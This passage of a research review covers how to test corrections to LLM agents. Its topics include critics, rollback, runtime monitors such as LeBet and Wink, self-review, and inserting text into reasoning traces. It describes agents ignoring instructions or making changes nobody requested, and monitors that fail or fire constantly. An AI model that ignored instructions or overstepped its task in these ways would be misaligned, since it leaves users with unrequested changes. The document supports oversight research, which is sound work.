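On HotPotQA and GAIA, no version of the critic beat the agent working alone. MiniMax-M2.1's success rate on HotPotQA fell from 64% to about 38%, which means that rollback disrupted at least 41% of the runs that would have succeeded, and more if it recovered any that would have failed. The share of MiniMax runs without an answer rose from 3.3% to 46.1%, because repeated rollbacks used up the agent's steps.

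The ALFWorld gains are much less certain than the MiniMax losses. Nine of the twelve figures went up and three went down, and every change was smaller than the roughly four points the experiment could reliably detect. The largest gain, 2.8 points for Qwen-3-8B with a warning, has a p-value of 0.014. But the test was one-sided, and the researchers tried four versions of the critic on each agent. The adjustment they prescribe for multiple comparisons would raise the p-value to about 0.056.

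It is unclear why MiniMax's success rate fell so much. Vasudev and colleagues note that calibration cut the number of interventions per task from 2.50 to 0.73 for GLM-4.7 but only from 2.78 to 2.71 for MiniMax. The number of interventions can't be the whole explanation, since GLM-4.7 scored 70.3% both with uncalibrated rollback and with no critic. They also say that MiniMax recovers less often after an intervention. This seems right, but their appendix table is hard to reconcile with the drop in MiniMax's success rate. It lists 61 recovered runs and 62 disrupted ones, which would leave the rate almost unchanged.

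### The missing control is a second run with no correction

Suppose that an agent succeeds at some task with probability $q$ when left alone and $q'$ when corrected, and that the two runs are independent. The task counts as recovered with probability $(1-q)q'$ and as disrupted with probability $q(1-q')$. The difference is

$$(1-q)\,q' - q\,(1-q') = q' - q$$

Luck affects $r$ and $d$, although it cancels out of the net change. If $q$ and $q'$ are both 0.5, the correction does nothing, but it appears to recover half of the failing runs and disrupt half of the successful ones.

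The paper's figures suggest how large this effect might be. Vasudev and colleagues report how an agent would score if it ran twice and someone always kept the better result. For Qwen-3-8B on HotPotQA, this raises success from 57% to 68%. They don't say that both runs were uncorrected, but their description of such cases as one random seed succeeding where another fails suggests it. If so, on 11 tasks in every 100 the first run fails and the second succeeds, and on another 11 the reverse happens. Rerunning the agent without a correction would then give a recovery rate of 11/43, or 26%, and a disruption rate of 11/57, or 19%.

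Comparable rates for calibrated rollback follow from another of their estimates, the gain if the critic intervened only on runs that were going to fail. For Qwen-3-8B that gain is 7.7 points, so 7.7 tasks in 100 were recovered. The success rate actually fell by 2.3 points, so about 10 in 100 must have gone the other way. The same sums for all three agents on HotPotQA give:

| Agent | Recovery, rollback | Recovery, plain rerun | Disruption, rollback | Disruption, plain rerun |
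|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 18% | 26% | 18% | 19% |
| GLM-4.7 | 16% | 23% | 9% | 10% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 11% | 31% | 47% | 17% |

Rollback clearly harmed MiniMax. For the other two agents, it disrupted no more good runs than a rerun would have. It also recovered fewer failed runs, so any loss to these agents was in failures that a fresh attempt would have fixed. In a second, smaller analysis in the paper, keeping the better of two runs gained only 5.3 points for Qwen-3-8B. By that figure, a rerun would disrupt about 9% of good runs, and luck would explain half of the apparent disruption rather than all of it.

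If every success in the ALFWorld pilot were pure luck, a plain rerun would recover 10.7% of the failures and lose 89% of the successes. The measured recovery rate, 12%, is barely above 10.7%, and nobody can tell how much of the 56% disruption rate was damage. For a correction that does nothing, the threshold $d/(r+d)$ always equals the failure rate $p$. Luck therefore moves the threshold towards the pilot's failure rate, which is a good reason not to apply the pilot's $r$ and $d$ to tasks of a different difficulty.

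Other experiments confirm that reruns differ a great deal. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that involve fixing real software bugs. They ran each set-up ten times, and its best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the set-up. One agent solved 34.4% of tasks on an average run, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and 15.5% on all five.

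Setting the *temperature* to zero, so that the model always picks the most likely token, didn't remove the variation, because rounding and the way servers batch requests can still change which token ranks highest. In one pair of runs at temperature zero, Qwen3-32B wrote the same first 93 tokens about a bug in the web framework Django. In one run, it then planned to search for a particular class, looked in a single file and failed. In the other, it planned to check the source code, searched the whole directory and fixed the bug.

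Scores on a single task can vary even more between runs. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, reports that a Qwen model scored 0.80 on an expense-reimbursement task in one run and 0.10 in another, while a Doubao model scored 0.10 all three times. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) proposes that developers report the *intraclass correlation*, roughly the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between tasks rather than between reruns. It found that this correlation depends on both task difficulty and model ability, so developers can't rely on a noise estimate from someone else's benchmark.

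### Branching from the same state

Much of the noise arises before the correction, because two runs of the same task drift apart in their first few steps. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, avoid this by splitting a single run in two. They gave ALFWorld tasks to Qwen3-14B at temperature zero. A quarter of the way through, they either left the agent's latest observation alone or replaced it with an outdated one from two actions earlier. The two branches then started from the same state and history. One continued without intervention, while in the other the harness performed an extra "look" action and showed the agent the result.

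On 106 tasks with correct observations, an immediate look recovered 2 runs and disrupted 6. With outdated observations, it recovered 17 and disrupted 10, a gain of 6.6 points with an interval from −2.8 to 16.0. The average alone does not show the 10 disrupted runs. In another set of 100 tasks, the corresponding changes were zero and +4 points.

Xiao and colleagues also tested whether the new information or the interruption itself helped the agent. On 67 tasks with outdated observations, they waited four actions and then tried three kinds of correction. The ordinary look raised success by 13.4 points. A look whose result they hid from the agent raised it by 10.4 points and rescued eight of the ten tasks that the ordinary look had rescued, so most of the gain didn't depend on the agent seeing the fresh observation. It is unclear why a look with no visible result helps, but the extra action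 may be enough to break a repetitive pattern. A prompt to replan added only 1.5 points, and on runs with nothing wrong it did the most harm of the three, lowering success by 14.9 points.

Branching doesn't remove all the luck, since each branch can still go differently if repeated. *Calibration Is Not Control* checks this by repeating both the corrected and the uncorrected branch five times from each of 72 states in ALFWorld and 72 in ScienceWorld, a simulation of simple science experiments. The repeats changed which action looked best in 4.2% of the ALFWorld states and 8.3% of the ScienceWorld states, mostly where the options were nearly equal. In those environments, at least, running each branch once is a reasonable guide.

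### When to step in

A critic that does harm might do less if a higher threshold made it intervene less often. Vasudev and colleagues tried thresholds from 0.4 to 0.9 for Qwen-3-8B on HotPotQA, with calibrated rollback. Success ranged from 43% to 54%, always below the 57% that the agent managed alone. The threshold doesn't seem to explain the differences between settings. The lowest, 0.4, should have caused the most interventions, but it scored 51%, while 0.5 scored 43%. The usual setting of 0.6 scored 51% here and 54.7% in the main experiment, so the best result in this test, 54% at 0.7, may be due to chance.

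The comparison with random timing is more informative. Rolling back a random 20% of steps gave 48.3% success, and rolling back a random 50% gave 41.7%, so interventions do harm roughly in proportion to their number. When random interventions were as frequent as the critic's, success was 49%, compared with 51% for the critic. With 100 questions, that two-point gap is too small to distinguish from chance. Although the critic ranks failing steps above successful ones 94% of the time, using it to choose when to intervene had no measurable benefit over random timing.

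The way the researchers measured the critic may partly explain this. Long failed runs contribute many more steps to the AUROC than runs that answer at once, so the AUROC is weak evidence of the critic's accuracy at step 0. That accuracy mattered on HotPotQA, where every disrupted run was one that the agent alone would have finished correctly by step 1. Vasudev and colleagues recommend forbidding interventions before step 2, and estimate that this would recover two or three points. This concentration of disrupted runs at the start is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the agent's successes ended that early. If almost all of them did, almost all disrupted runs would have to be among them, regardless of when the critic intervened.

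Waiting to intervene isn't always better. On ALFWorld, allowing interventions only after step 5 lowered the success rate with rollback to 4.3%, compared with 6.9% to 7.9% without the rule and 5.8% with no critic. With warnings, the rule erased the gain, leaving success at 5.8%. These differences are small enough to be noise, but one would expect them because a household chore takes many steps, so an early correction has no finished answer to spoil and a late one leaves less time to recover.

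Another reason to wait is that agents fix many of their own mistakes. Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, labelled 1,403 errors in 1,259 recorded runs. Agents later fixed 54.8% of their errors on desktop tasks, in a median of two steps, and 32.8% on web tasks, in a median of three. Someone who waited two steps before interrupting a desktop agent would therefore find at least a quarter of the errors already fixed. Waiting for the rest can take much longer, as the slowest recovery took 78 steps. Waiting is also a poor rule for an action that can't be undone.

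Duan and colleagues trained a predictor to judge, when an agent made an error, whether the agent would fix it. Depending on the agent, the predictor identified 59% to 75% of the errors that persisted, and roughly 30% of the errors it predicted would persist went away without help. This makes it useful but far from decisive. They did not test any corrections, so their results show how often help is unnecessary but not whether it would have worked in the remaining cases.

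Other triggers have more basic faults. *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing* (2026) examined monitors that track something like an agent's accumulated frustration and fire when it passes a threshold. In five runs of 28 to 59 actions, the modelled frustration built up and never came down, so the monitors eventually fired almost constantly. Human annotators also agreed poorly on when someone should have intervened, so their judgements are a doubtful standard for training or grading a monitor. This is a reason to score interventions by their outcomes.

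### What a limit on false alarms guarantees

A monitor that checks a run at every step has many chances to raise a false alarm. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn then Bet*, deal with this by treating the monitor as a gambler who bets that the run is in trouble. Their system, LeBet, learns a set of warning rules from past runs, which combine simple checks such as whether a tool call has failed or the agent has repeated an action. At each step $s$, let $X_s$ be 1 if any of the rules holds and 0 if none does. The gambler starts with one unit of money, and after $t$ steps has

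$$E_t = \prod_{s=1}^{t} \frac{e^{\lambda X_s}}{1 - b + b\,e^{\lambda}}$$

where $b$ is a reference rate, meant to be at least as high as the rate at which the rules hold in healthy runs, and $\lambda$ is the size of the bet. The denominator is the average value of the numerator when the rules hold with probability $b$. In a healthy run the gambler therefore makes no money on average. By a standard result about fair games, the chance that such a gambler's money ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$, however many times one looks. LeBet stops the run when that happens.

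In the LeBet experiment, $\alpha$ was 0.01, $b$ was 0.78 and $\lambda$ was about 0.33. Each step on which a rule holds multiplies the money by 1.066, and each step on which none holds multiplies it by 0.768. The money takes at least 73 steps to reach 100, even if a rule holds at every step. So LeBet can't stop a run before step 73, although its settings allow it to do so from step 50. This prevents it from disrupting an agent at step 0, but makes it useless for tasks that take 15 steps.

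The experiment allowed for the reference rate being too low in 10% of healthy runs, which would bring the limit on false alarms to 11% in the ideal case. The full guarantee adds further terms because LeBet learns its rules from a finite sample. These terms depend on how much the rules would change with slightly different training runs. The guarantee also assumes that future runs resemble past ones, and a new model or a new kind of task breaks that assumption.

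A test of LeBet used the 8-billion-parameter model Ministral 3 on 120 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a smaller set of software bugs. LeBet stopped 29 of the 98 runs that would have failed and 3 of the 22 that would have succeeded. Its false-alarm rate was therefore 13.6%, with a 95% interval from about 5% to 33%, which is too wide to show whether the limit holds. Stopping runs early saved 34% of the tokens but reduced the number of solved tasks from 22 to 19. As a correction, LeBet has a recovery rate of zero, because a stopped run can't succeed.

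The same alarm could trigger a correction instead of a stop. Of the 32 runs it flagged, 29 (91%) were going to fail, so the rule $p > d/(r+d)$ applies within this group with $p = 0.91$. Even a correction that ruined all three healthy runs would break even if it rescued three of the 29 failing ones. A good alarm raises $p$, but it doesn't measure $r$, the share of failing runs that the correction would rescue. Some runs can't be saved by the time anyone can tell that they are failing.

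*Calibration Is Not Control* measured how often this happens by branching from ALFWorld states, with the option of handing the task to an expert. Among states with a predicted failure risk above 70%, handing over was the best choice in 46% and giving up in 48%. The two kinds of state were mixed together across the whole range of predicted risk, so no threshold could separate them. Making the probabilities more accurate didn't help. In one case, calibration cut a confidence score's average error from 0.463 to 0.006 without changing the quality of the resulting decisions.

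Changing what the monitor learned to predict did help. The researchers kept the same inputs and type of model, but trained it to predict how well a run would go after a handover instead of whether the agent alone would fail. The average loss compared with the best available choice fell from 0.51 to 0.09. They then tested a fuller version of this approach on 300 new tasks, with GPT-5.4 taking over from much smaller agents. A monitor that went by the risk of failure handed over 48% of runs, and 37% of all runs succeeded. The monitor trained on outcomes handed over 35%, and 45% of all runs succeeded, compared with 40% when every run was handed over. The advantage was small on two question-answering benchmarks, where the only help available was having the same model check its answer.

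Xiao and colleagues trained a similar system on their paired branches. It estimates the chance of success with and without the extra look, and weights possible harm twice as heavily as possible benefit. Over 300 test runs, it recovered 11 and disrupted 2, raising success from 70.3% to 73.3%, and it never interfered when the observations were correct. A monitor that only looked for anomalies and intervened about as often recovered 6 and disrupted none. The two systems differ by one percentage point, well within the margin of error, so for now the main evidence for predicting benefit rather than failure is the handover experiment.

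### A procedure for testing a correction

The following steps put these results together for someone who has a correction in mind and an agent to try it on.

1. Fix everything that will be in use later: the model, the harness, the trigger and what the correction does. Take tasks from the work the agent will really do, and decide in advance what counts as success. Vasudev and colleagues themselves doubt that rates from question answering would carry over to coding.
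2. Run the agent until the trigger first fires, and save the state at that point. Continue from there three times, twice without the correction and once with it. Runs on which the trigger never fires can't be affected, so they need no second copy. If the environment can't be restored, run each whole task three times instead, and expect more noise.
3. Count how many runs the correction recovers ($C$) and disrupts ($B$) compared with the first uncorrected run. Then make the same comparison between the two uncorrected runs, which gives the recoveries and disruptions that happen by luck.
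4. Work out the net change, $(C-B)/N$, and an approximate 95% interval of $\pm 1.96\sqrt{B + C - (C-B)^2/N}\,/N$. If some tasks appear more than once, resample whole tasks to get the interval, because repeats of a task aren't independent.
5. Turn the correction on if the whole interval is above zero and the gain is worth the cost. If the interval includes zero, collect more runs or leave the correction off.
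6. To find out why a correction works, add a branch with a dummy version, such as the same intervention at random times or with its content hidden.

In an invented example with 200 saved states, the correction recovers 32 runs and disrupts 14, while each of the two uncorrected runs succeeds on 12 tasks where the other fails. The net gain is 9 percentage points, with an interval from about 2.5 to 15.5, so the correction helps. Most of the 14 disruptions would probably have happened anyway, so rewording the correction to eliminate them would be a waste of effort.

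The number of runs needed depends on how small a change one needs to detect. If luck alone changes the result on 22% of tasks, as it may for Qwen-3-8B on HotPotQA, a pilot with 50 pairs of full runs estimates the net change to within about 13 percentage points either way. That is precise enough to detect a drop as large as MiniMax's. Detecting a five-point change reliably would take about 690 pairs. For comparisons between separate runs of a 500-task benchmark, Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a two-point improvement takes about nine runs of the whole benchmark for each version of the agent, and detecting a one-point improvement takes 36.

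Anyone who uses the results to adjust the trigger, for instance by choosing the best of six thresholds, should repeat the test on new tasks, because the best threshold's result will be partly due to chance. The test also needs repeating whenever the model changes.

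## Giving the agent feedback, or asking it to check itself

Most corrections are messages, because anyone who can talk to an agent can send one. Messages differ in how much new information they give the agent. A *review request* asks the agent to check its work without giving it any new information. A *bare warning* from a user or a critic tells the agent that something is wrong, but not what. *Specific feedback* contains evidence, such as the output of a failed test, or an instruction, such as the right argument for a command.

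Asking a model to review its answer can push it to change a correct one, even though it is free to keep the answer if it finds no mistake. People seldom ask for a check on work they are happy with, so the request suggests an error. Asking for a list of problems also tends to produce one, and once a criticism is in the context, a revised answer is the natural continuation. A bare warning that the answer is wrong pushes the model harder toward revising because it asserts the error, but like the review request, it doesn't help the model tell a right answer from a wrong one.

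### Self-correction without outside feedback

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested asking the leading models of the time to review their own answers. Each model answered a question, then went through up to two rounds of reviewing its answer for problems and answering again with the review in its context. GPT-3.5 did 1,319 grade-school maths problems and 1,221 multiple-choice common-sense questions, and the other models did 200 of each. The table gives the percentage correct at first, after one review and after two.

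| Model | Maths | Common sense |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75.9, 75.1, 74.7 | 75.8, 38.1, 41.8 |
| GPT-4 | 95.5, 91.5, 89.0 | 82.0, 79.5, 80.0 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 91.5, 88.0, 90.0 | 84.0, 81.5, 83.0 |
| Llama-2 | 62.0, 43.5, 36.5 | 64.0, 37.5, 36.5 |

Every model got worse. In maths, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer about three-quarters of the time, and when it changed an answer, the change was more often from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Accuracy fell more on the common-sense questions, probably because their wrong options look plausible, so a model looking for a different answer easily finds one.

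Earlier studies had reported gains from self-correction, but they used the answer key to decide when to stop, so the model never reviewed a right answer. With the answer key, GPT-3.5 rose from 75.8% to 89.7% on the common-sense questions. Random guessing could account for most of this gain. Each question has five options, so after a wrong first answer, a model guessing at random among the remaining four would find the right one within two attempts half the time, which would raise its score to 87.9%.

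Huang and colleagues also varied the wording of the review prompt. GPT-4-Turbo's maths score fell 3.5 points after one review with a prompt to find any serious problems, but only half a point with a prompt to verify its answer and explain why. The same change in wording helped Llama-2 in maths but lowered its score on common-sense questions to 24%, so no version they tried was safe. Voting was a better use of extra computation. When several copies of GPT-3.5 debated maths problems, producing nine responses per problem, they got 83.0% right, while a majority vote over nine separate answers got 88.2%.

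### What has changed in newer models

Self-review now helps on some tasks, mainly those where checking an answer is much easier than finding it. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, repeated the experiment with five more recent models. One task was to find true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula, which a model can check by substituting them in. The others included hard reasoning puzzles and expert-level exam questions. Dividing their counts by the number of answers that started wrong or right gives these recovery and disruption rates for three of the models:

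| Model | Logical formulas | Multiple-choice puzzles | Expert questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74%, 0% | 20%, 38% | 12%, 77% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 68%, 0.5% | 11%, 8% | 17%, 63% |
| Gemini Pro | 100%, 0% | 25%, 3% | 16%, 27% |

(Gemini Pro is version 3 in the first two columns and 2.5 in the last.)

On the formulas, a review does almost no harm. On the expert questions, Haiku changed 77% of its right answers, yet its score rose from 11% to 13.5% because it had so few right answers to lose. Stav and colleagues report disruption as a share of all questions, which makes it look much milder, at no more than 13.25%. Many of Haiku's first answers to the expert questions may have been guesses, in which case the review mostly replaced one guess with another. The study didn't rerun the questions without a review, so we can't tell how many right answers were lost by chance and how many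 were lost because of the review.

Knowledge-heavy problems are a harder case, because checking a solution takes nearly the same knowledge as solving the problem. In *MatSciBench*, Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2025) had five models without built-in reasoning review their answers to materials-science questions. The review made 342 correct answers wrong and corrected 233 wrong ones. In 70% of the cases where a correct answer became wrong, the model had found a fault that was not there. The review did more harm on easy questions than on hard ones, as expected if the harm depends on how many answers were correct to begin with. Letting the same models write and run Python code raised the scores of four of the five, presumably because the output gave them information they couldn't get by rereading.

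A separate reviewer may find more errors than an agent checking its own work. In *RiddleBench* (2025), the reasoning model QwQ 32B recognised flaws in its own logic 17.3% of the time and in another model's logic 44.1% of the time. Both figures cover only flawed reasoning, so they don't show how often a model reviewing its own work or another's would object to a sound argument.

Models that reason at length before answering are generally better at keeping a correct answer when someone merely expresses doubt. *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) tested nine such models on factual questions they had answered correctly, sending eight challenges in random order that ranged from "Are you sure?" to claims that most people disagreed. By the paper's main measure of consistency, eight of the nine were steadier than the older GPT-4o. GPT-OSS-120B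 changed its answer at least once on 30 of 621 questions, and GPT-5.2 on 76 of 576. Claude 4.5 was the exception, with 347 of 664, though it often changed back later. About a quarter of all failures followed messages that contained no information. Suggesting a specific wrong answer was the most reliable way to make a model abandon a correct one.

In *Certainty robustness*, Saadat and Nemzer (2026) asked "Are you sure?" after each of 200 reasoning and maths questions. GPT-5.2's correct answers fell from 133 to 67, while Gemini 3 Pro's rose from 169 to 174. GPT-5.2's drop is hard to reconcile with its steadiness in the other experiment. The questions were different, and the amount of reasoning that each set-up allowed may have been too. The scoring may also have missed some replies that confirmed the answer without restating it.

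*The Calibration Floor* (2026) splits the change in accuracy after a self-review into cases where the scorer could read both the original and revised answers and cases where it could read only one. For the small and mid-sized models it covers, formatting accounted for nearly all of the difference between self-review appearing to help and appearing to harm. Anyone measuring recovery and disruption should therefore read a sample of the changed answers before trusting either rate.

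### Adding words to a bare warning

Vasudev and colleagues tested on HotPotQA whether their critic's warnings would do less harm if they included an explanation. Whenever the critic intervened, the agent's own model replaced the stock warning with a short explanation based on the task, the run so far and the suspect action. Qwen-3-8B's score rose from 49.7% with the stock warning to 54.0% with the explanation, still below the 57.0% it managed alone. MiniMax-M2.1's score fell from 36.7% to 24.7%, against 64.0% alone, so the explanations must have disrupted at least 61% of the runs that the model would otherwise have got right.

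These explanations were longer than the warning, but they contained no new evidence. Their author had the same knowledge as the agent, and the prompt template for this experiment assumed the agent was wrong, because it gave the critic's estimated probability of failure and asked for a different approach. In effect, MiniMax received an argument against its answer even when the answer was right. MiniMax's loss of 12 points is larger than the experiment's noise, while Qwen's gain of 4.3 points is within it.

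The earlier comparison of visible and silent warnings, in which the text seemed to help GLM-4.7, has another weakness. It gave GLM 71.0% with the visible warning and 68.7% with the silent one, but in the main experiment the same visible warning averaged only 66.7% over three runs. The first of those runs scored 71%, so the comparison may have set a single run against an average of three. For rollback, Qwen scored one point higher with the visible message and GLM two points higher, differences again too small to distinguish from chance.

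### Specific feedback, and models that don't absorb it

The best evidence that specific feedback helps comes from *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), which compares revisions of the same flawed answer made with and without a user's comment. In natural conversations, a large model fixed 70% of the problems without the comment and 89% with it, while a small model fixed 26% without it and 53% with it. On answers the researchers had deliberately damaged, the small model improved more, from 43% to 78%. Both revisions were second attempts, so the difference is due to the content of the comment.

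But good feedback doesn't guarantee a good revision. *CCTU* (2026) tests whether models can use tools while obeying constraints, and returns detailed feedback when they break one. Claude Opus 4.6 corrected 65% of its errors, while OpenAI's o3 corrected only 19%. Reasoning mode helped some models and hurt others, which the paper attributes to models persisting with a wrong approach while they reason about it.

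*Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested how far feedback can improve a model's answers by making the feedback nearly ideal. When a model got a problem wrong, GPT-4.1 mini explained the mistake, using the correct answer and, where available, the full solution. A filter kept the final answer out of the explanation. The model could try ten times. Scores rose quickly for two to four rounds and then flattened. On problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, even the best models finished 15 to 25 points below what they would have scored if they had absorbed all the feedback.

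Feedback with explanations helped Llama-4-Maverick reach 73.3% on the same competition problems, 26.7 points more than when it was told only that its answer was wrong. But models often went back to an answer they had already tried. On a four-option question, a solver that crossed off each rejected option would be right by the fourth attempt, yet models kept choosing the same one or two options. Jiang and colleagues found no link between this repetition and the model's confidence, the familiarity of the topic or the number of reasoning steps. Generating 25 answers and discarding any that had already failed helped somewhat. If an agent keeps repeating a failed command after a correct explanation, blocking that exact command may therefore work better than explaining again.

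These studies of specific feedback don't establish a disruption rate. Jiang and colleagues left right answers alone, so their scores could not fall, and the user-feedback comparison began with answers that already had a problem. Li and colleagues challenged only right answers, so their experiment could not measure how often feedback corrects wrong ones. The messages and tasks also differ, so the two kinds of result can't simply be combined. Specific feedback also does harm when it is wrong. Li and colleagues suggested specific wrong answers, and in the experiments by Mao and colleagues, specific false accusations led agents to damage finished work.

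### Watching coding agents at work

A system at Meta gives specific feedback to agents that are still working. Nanda, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Wink*, built it after reading runs that the company's engineers had marked with a "dislike". They sorted the misbehaviour into three classes:

- *Specification drift*: the agent ignores an instruction or makes changes that nobody requested.
- *Reasoning problems*: the agent gets stuck in a loop, for instance by calling the same tool three or more times in a row.
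- *Tool call failures*: the agent keeps sending invalid arguments or calling tools that don't exist.

At least one of these problems occurred in 29% of about 43,000 runs. Newer models still had some of them. Claude Opus 4.5 ignored instructions less often than Sonnet 4.5 but got stuck in loops more often, in 3.6% of runs compared with 2.2%.

Wink sends the run so far to a language model every few steps (five, in one of the experiments) while the agent keeps working. If the model detects one of the misbehaviours, Wink adds guidance, usually concrete, to the agent's context, where the user doesn't see it. When an agent started reading a code change by hand after a user had asked for a particular review tool, Wink named the tool and its settings, and the agent ran it. When another agent kept rereading an unchanged file, Wink told it to reuse the copy already in its history.

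Nanda and colleagues report that 90.9% of runs with one intervention recovered, and 79.1% of runs with several. "Recovered" has a different meaning here than in the critic experiments. A language model judged from the next 15 steps whether the misbehaviour had stopped and the agent was making progress, not whether the task succeeded. In a manual check of a few dozen runs, 86% of those the judge had marked as recovered had in fact recovered. More importantly, the figures have no control group, and agents often stop misbehaving without help. Nanda and colleagues mention runs in which the guidance arrived after the agent had already corrected itself.

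In a controlled comparison, Wink only recorded misbehaviour in some runs and also corrected it in others. It detected misbehaviour in 18.6% of checks without correction and 15.1% with it. This looks like a real improvement, but it is far from 90%. The reported p-value of 0.00003 was calculated as if the roughly 8,000 checks were independent, though they came from about 1,470 runs. If all the checks within a run tended to agree, the difference would no longer be clearly distinguishable from chance.

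The live test ran Wink on half of the traffic for 15 days. Failed tool calls and interventions by engineers each fell by 4.2%, and tokens per session fell by 5.3%. Nanda and colleagues do not count disrupted runs, but this matters less in such a test because the results for the group with Wink include any runs it spoils. The drop in interventions is therefore modest evidence that Wink helps more than it harms. The evidence is indirect, since engineers may not notice a spoiled run and none of the measures tests whether the work was correct. Guidance about specification drift also sometimes made the agent stop and ask the user a question, which is a drawback, though perhaps an acceptable one.

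Even concrete guidance often failed to help the agent recover. In the runs that didn't recover, the agent ignored the guidance in 37% and stopped work too early in 22%. In the runs that did, the most common pattern was an escape from a loop (39%), followed by a reminder of the original task with an updated plan (26%).

A *process reward model*, which scores the intermediate steps of a run instead of only the result, can play the same part as Wink's detector. Nanda and colleagues describe one for coding agents, SWE-PRM, which watches for redundant exploration, loops and failure to stop. *SWE-TRACE* (2026) first trains an agent against a rubric-based scorer of this general kind, then uses the same scorer to guide the agent while it works. Its main measure is the share of software issues resolved. Any runs that the guidance spoils lower that share, but the share alone doesn't show how many there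 were.

A scorer can also compare several candidate steps before the agent takes one. This avoids the risk of telling the agent that it has gone wrong, but a poor scorer can still pick a worse step.

### Added text can disturb what the agent is tracking

A message can disrupt a run even if it contains no criticism. In the main experiment of *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Qwen3-8B with reasoning turned off kept a ledger of 400 records. For each record, it wrote a running count, a code and the sum of two numbers, and noted whether the code had appeared before. With no interruptions, it made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. When a block of irrelevant text preceded every record, the count went wrong in all 20 runs, and again in all 20 on another machine. On the first machine, 63% of lines had the wrong count. The model got the codes and sums right about as often as before,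 so someone who spot-checked only those would have missed the counting errors.

Adding relevant text was no safer for the count. A list of the codes already seen cut errors in spotting repeated codes by about three quarters, but it also broke the count in all 20 runs, typically by step 18. Repeating the task's rules before each record, an obvious fix when an agent seems to have forgotten them, broke the count in 6 of 8 runs, and a mistake about repeated codes occurred within 25 steps in all 8.

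Stating the correct count just before each record prevented the errors. Over 200 steps with the irrelevant text, 15 of 20 runs went wrong without this reminder and none with it. A neutral text of the same length didn't help. A single reminder after the first error worked much less reliably. Of the 15 runs that received one, 4 kept the right count to the end, 4 recovered for a while and then went wrong again, and 5 never recovered and kept counting from their own wrong number.

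The experiment used a small model on an artificial task and added extra text before every record. A person might send an agent only one message in a hundred steps, which is probably much less disruptive. The results are more relevant to automatic monitors and memory systems that add text at every turn.

### Writing the message, and noticing a misfire

A useful message includes an observation the agent can check, the extent of the problem, and the next action. For example, a message to a coding agent might read: "The leap-year test fails: expected 29 February, got 1 March. The parser's tests pass, so leave it alone. Rerun the failing test before editing anything." The test result provides evidence that a bare statement like "your date handling is wrong" would lack. Telling the agent to leave the parser alone protects code that already works. Rerunning the test gives the agent a chance to discover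 that the message is mistaken or out of date before it changes a file.

If the agent is keeping a count or a list of finished items, the message should also give its current state, and the harness may have to repeat it. A person who only suspects an error can ask for a check with a definite result, such as running a program, instead of asking whether the agent is sure. An automatic critic often produces only a probability of failure, and even if that probability is accurate, there may be no useful message to send.

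Three of the runs that Vasudev and colleagues describe are examples of misfires. In all three, Qwen-3-8B had the right answer at step 0.

- *A sudden change of strategy.* The question was whether John Updike and Tom Clancy had both published more than 15 bestsellers. After one warning, the agent stopped answering in words and submitted a line of code that compared two variables. The reasoning was right, but the answer should have been "yes".
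- *Repeated checking.* Asked for the year in which a certain variety show began, the agent had 1974. After three interventions and a long search, it settled on 2004.
- *An abandoned correct answer.* Asked for a Cantonese slang term for Westerners, the agent had "gweilo". After three interventions, it gave Chinese characters instead of the romanised word that the question called for.

Each of these can also happen in a successful correction. The agent that switched from Nick Carter to Brady Seals rightly changed its strategy, searched, and dropped its first answer. The difference is whether the agent, after receiving the message, found something that justified the change before making it. This is easier to check if the harness saves the agent's answer or plan just before each message arrives. The rate of change across many runs also helps, because when an agent revises nearly everything, a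 revision is no longer a sign that the original was wrong. In a word-association game that Stav and colleagues included, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its clue after 99% of review requests and scored lower as a result.

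## Inserting text into reasoning that is still under way

A message usually reaches an agent between steps. But many models write pages of reasoning before each step, and anyone reading that reasoning may spot a mistake well before the model acts on it. The harness can then stop the model partway through its reasoning, add text and let it continue.

### How a harness reopens the reasoning

A reasoning model writes its working, or *reasoning trace*, between two markers and gives its answer after the closing one. Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, describe an insertion as two calls to the model. In the first call, the model $M$ receives a question $q$ and reasons until the harness stops it at a point $X$. The second call supplies the question, the reasoning so far ($r_{:X}$) and the inserted text ($i$). The model then writes the rest of its reasoning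 ($r'$) and an answer ($a'$):

$$M(q) \mapsto r_{:X}, \qquad M(q,\, r_{:X},\, i) \mapsto (r', a')$$

Only text carries over from one call to the next. Markers separate the user's turn from the model's, but nothing inside the trace records who wrote each sentence. An inserted correction therefore appears as one of the model's own thoughts unless its wording indicates another source.

Inserting text into a model's reasoning requires access to that reasoning, which the makers of closed models generally don't give, so most of the evidence comes from open-weight models. Wu and colleagues approximated this with GPT-5.4-Mini by turning off its built-in reasoning and having it write out its thoughts in its answer. It failed in the same ways as the open-weight models, but this setup made it much weaker than usual, so the result is poor evidence about its normal reasoning.

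### Whether the model notices

A model can continue from inserted text as if the thought were its own, follow it as an instruction, or react to it as an anomaly. Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, tested how well four large open-weight models notice that reasoning has been altered. They altered half of a set of reasoning traces, warned the models about possible changes, and asked whether each trace had been changed. Accuracy was usually only a little above the 50% expected from guessing, even when the researchers had deleted the second half of the trace or swapped in another model's reasoning. Without the warning, the models did no better than chance. They were also no better at spotting changes to their own reasoning than to another model's, so they don't seem to be especially sensitive to their own style.

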